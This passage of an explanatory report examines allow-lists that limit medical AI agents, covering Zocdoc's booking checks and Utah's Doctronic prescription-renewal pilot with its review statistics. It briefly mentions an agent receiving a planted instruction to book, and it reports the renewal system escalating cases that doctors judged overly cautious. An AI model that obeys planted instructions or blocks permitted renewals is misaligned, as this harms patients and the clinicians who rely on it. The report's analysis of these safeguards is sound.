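If $P$ is the set of permissions in the token and $O$ the set of times that Zocdoc has offered, a booking for time $s$ can go through only if

$$\texttt{external.appointment.write} \in P \;\wedge\; s \in O$$

Both conditions are allow-lists. The first keeps a search-only program from booking anything, even if a planted instruction tells it to. The second stops an agent from inventing a time, squeezing a patient in between two others or booking a Sunday, without a separate rule against each. A practice that wants to keep its Friday afternoons for urgent cases can leave them out of the times it offers.

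Zocdoc generates its list of appointment times from current availability each time a program requests it, so unlike the lists that operators maintain themselves, it can't become a year out of date. Somebody else can still take a slot in the minute between offer and booking, in which case the booking fails.

These limits control when and where the patient is seen, but they do little to control the reason for the visit. The program picks the visit reason by its code, and the check can only confirm that the code exists or that the provider accepts it. The woman with the heavy arm could get a valid appointment for a blood pressure check. An agent might mention her arm in the request's free-text notes field, but the notes might go unread until she arrives.

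The consent rule is harder to enforce than the rule about times. The documentation's sample request has fields for insurance and a phone number but none for consent. If a program gets its token by having a user sign in and approve its access, Zocdoc has some evidence that the user permitted access in general, but not that they agreed to a particular appointment. A program can also get a token by identifying only itself, in which case Zocdoc has to trust the developer to have obtained consent. Registration helps because Zocdoc can cut off a registered agent that books without asking.

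#### Providers who joined without deciding to

Patients consent to each booking an agent makes, but doctors on Zocdoc didn't have to consent to receiving these bookings. When Gemini became able to book appointments in August, Zocdoc (2026) announced that providers already on its platform were "automatically enabled", with nothing further to set up. The announcement doesn't mention a way to opt out. Pennic (2026) reports in *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse* that Meta's assistant, Muse, followed on 3 December.

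This is similar to Amazon's default policy for cloud accounts, which allows each new service until an administrator blocks it. The arguments for it are similar too. Doctors joined Zocdoc to fill their slots, the same limits on appointment times apply whichever assistant is booking, and waiting for each of 200,000 providers to decide separately would have delayed the service by months. But a practice may have been comfortable with online booking because patients read its instructions on the page, and it can't be sure that an assistant passes them on.

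#### Health systems that may keep agents out

Zocdoc's chief executive calls its decision a "contrarian move". Others in American healthcare are warier. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, says patients' agents are coming and health systems must either block them or build their own agents (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

A health system has a good safety reason to build its own booking agent. Its own agent can read the patient's record, so it can check for a referral, detect when a patient with a heart condition asks for a routine slot, and pass the call to the system's nurses. An outside agent has only what the patient tells it and what the booking service returns. The health system can also test its own agent before each release, but it learns about changes to an outside agent only from the bookings that agent makes.

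Booking agents are hard to block because they can work through an ordinary website, as the travel agent Vayo does. Blocking them can also affect patients, since someone who can't use an assistant may phone, wait and give up. An allow-list of registered agents is probably safer than a ban the site can't enforce, because it gives the health system someone to contact when something goes wrong.

Both sides have a commercial interest, since Zocdoc makes money by bringing in patients and a hospital would rather its patients didn't shop around. Zocdoc says its typical patient gets an appointment within 24 to 72 hours, compared with a national average of over 31 days. The comparison is skewed in Zocdoc's favor because doctors who list open slots online are the ones who have them. TechTarget's *Zocdoc opens appointment scheduling architecture to health partners* also reports the company's claim that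 bookings through one insurer, Blue Shield of California, rose by 600%. Neither figure includes how many appointments were for the wrong visit type or too late for the problem, which a hospital would need to know when deciding whether to open its calendar.

### Utah's list of 192 drugs

The most detailed public allow-list for a medical agent covers prescriptions, not appointments. In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew residents' prescriptions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't let an AI program handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it won't intervene.

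The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's published *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew only drugs on a list of 192, given by generic name from acetaminophen to vitamin E. The system may not handle controlled substances, start a new prescription or change a treatment. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only a limited number of times before the patient has to see a clinician.

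A renewal starts with proof of identity and a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks that the names match and looks up the prescription in a national database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise, the system asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, then recommends the renewal or escalates it. Patients and pharmacists can demand a human review at any point.

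Each entry in the schedule gives a drug's name, class and one or two diagnoses, but no strength, and hardly any entries show how the patient takes the drug (the lidocaine patch is an exception). Doctronic's own page, *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, excludes injectable drugs, yet the schedule includes medroxyprogesterone for contraception, which patients take as an injection, so checking the name alone would allow a drug that the exclusion forbids. The same page gives the number of drugs as 190. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the scheme leaves out pain management drugs, although ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib are all on the schedule. These small differences don't matter much while doctors check every renewal, but the software can follow only one version.

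#### The first five months

The agreement sets three phases. Doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The pilot was still in the first phase when the state released five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and the doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

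Those percentages give the following picture for every 100 requests, if an overly cautious escalation means that the renewal would have been fine:

| | Doctor: renewal is fine | Doctor: more is needed |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| System escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The system blocked 8.7 of the 74.2 requests that could have gone through, or 12%. Without a doctor checking, it would have let through 6.5 of the 25.8 that needed something more, or 25%. The headline agreement of 91% obscures the 25% figure because most requests are straightforward. Still, a doctor who wants a laboratory result first has not necessarily prevented an injury. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, reports that the disagreements so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate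 risk" and that nobody had reported a serious incident.

The allow-list can't prevent these errors, because they involve drugs on the list. Like a list of tool names for cancellations, an allow-list for renewals keeps the system away from whole categories, but something else has to make the decision about each patient.

The doctors who judged the system work with Doctronic, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has begun an independent review. Even a perfect first phase would prove little about rare harms, since 250 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1.2%. Becker's Hospital Review describes the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement counts patients, so the first phase could consist largely of people on blood pressure tablets and include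 hardly anyone on the blood thinners that the list also permits. The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

#### Who may change the list

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, but it offered to share the data with the board (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

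That answer applies only to the first phase. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford warning of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The agreement makes this possible because the director of the state's AI office can approve amendments to the company's proposal in writing, after consulting the licensing division. The state can also cancel the agreement at any time, for any reason.

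According to the status page, the office has no robust evidence yet that patients benefit, because most of those measurements belong to the later phases, though people have mentioned round-the-clock service and help in other languages. Utah has expanded without waiting for that evidence, and by October it had four such pilots, with Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.
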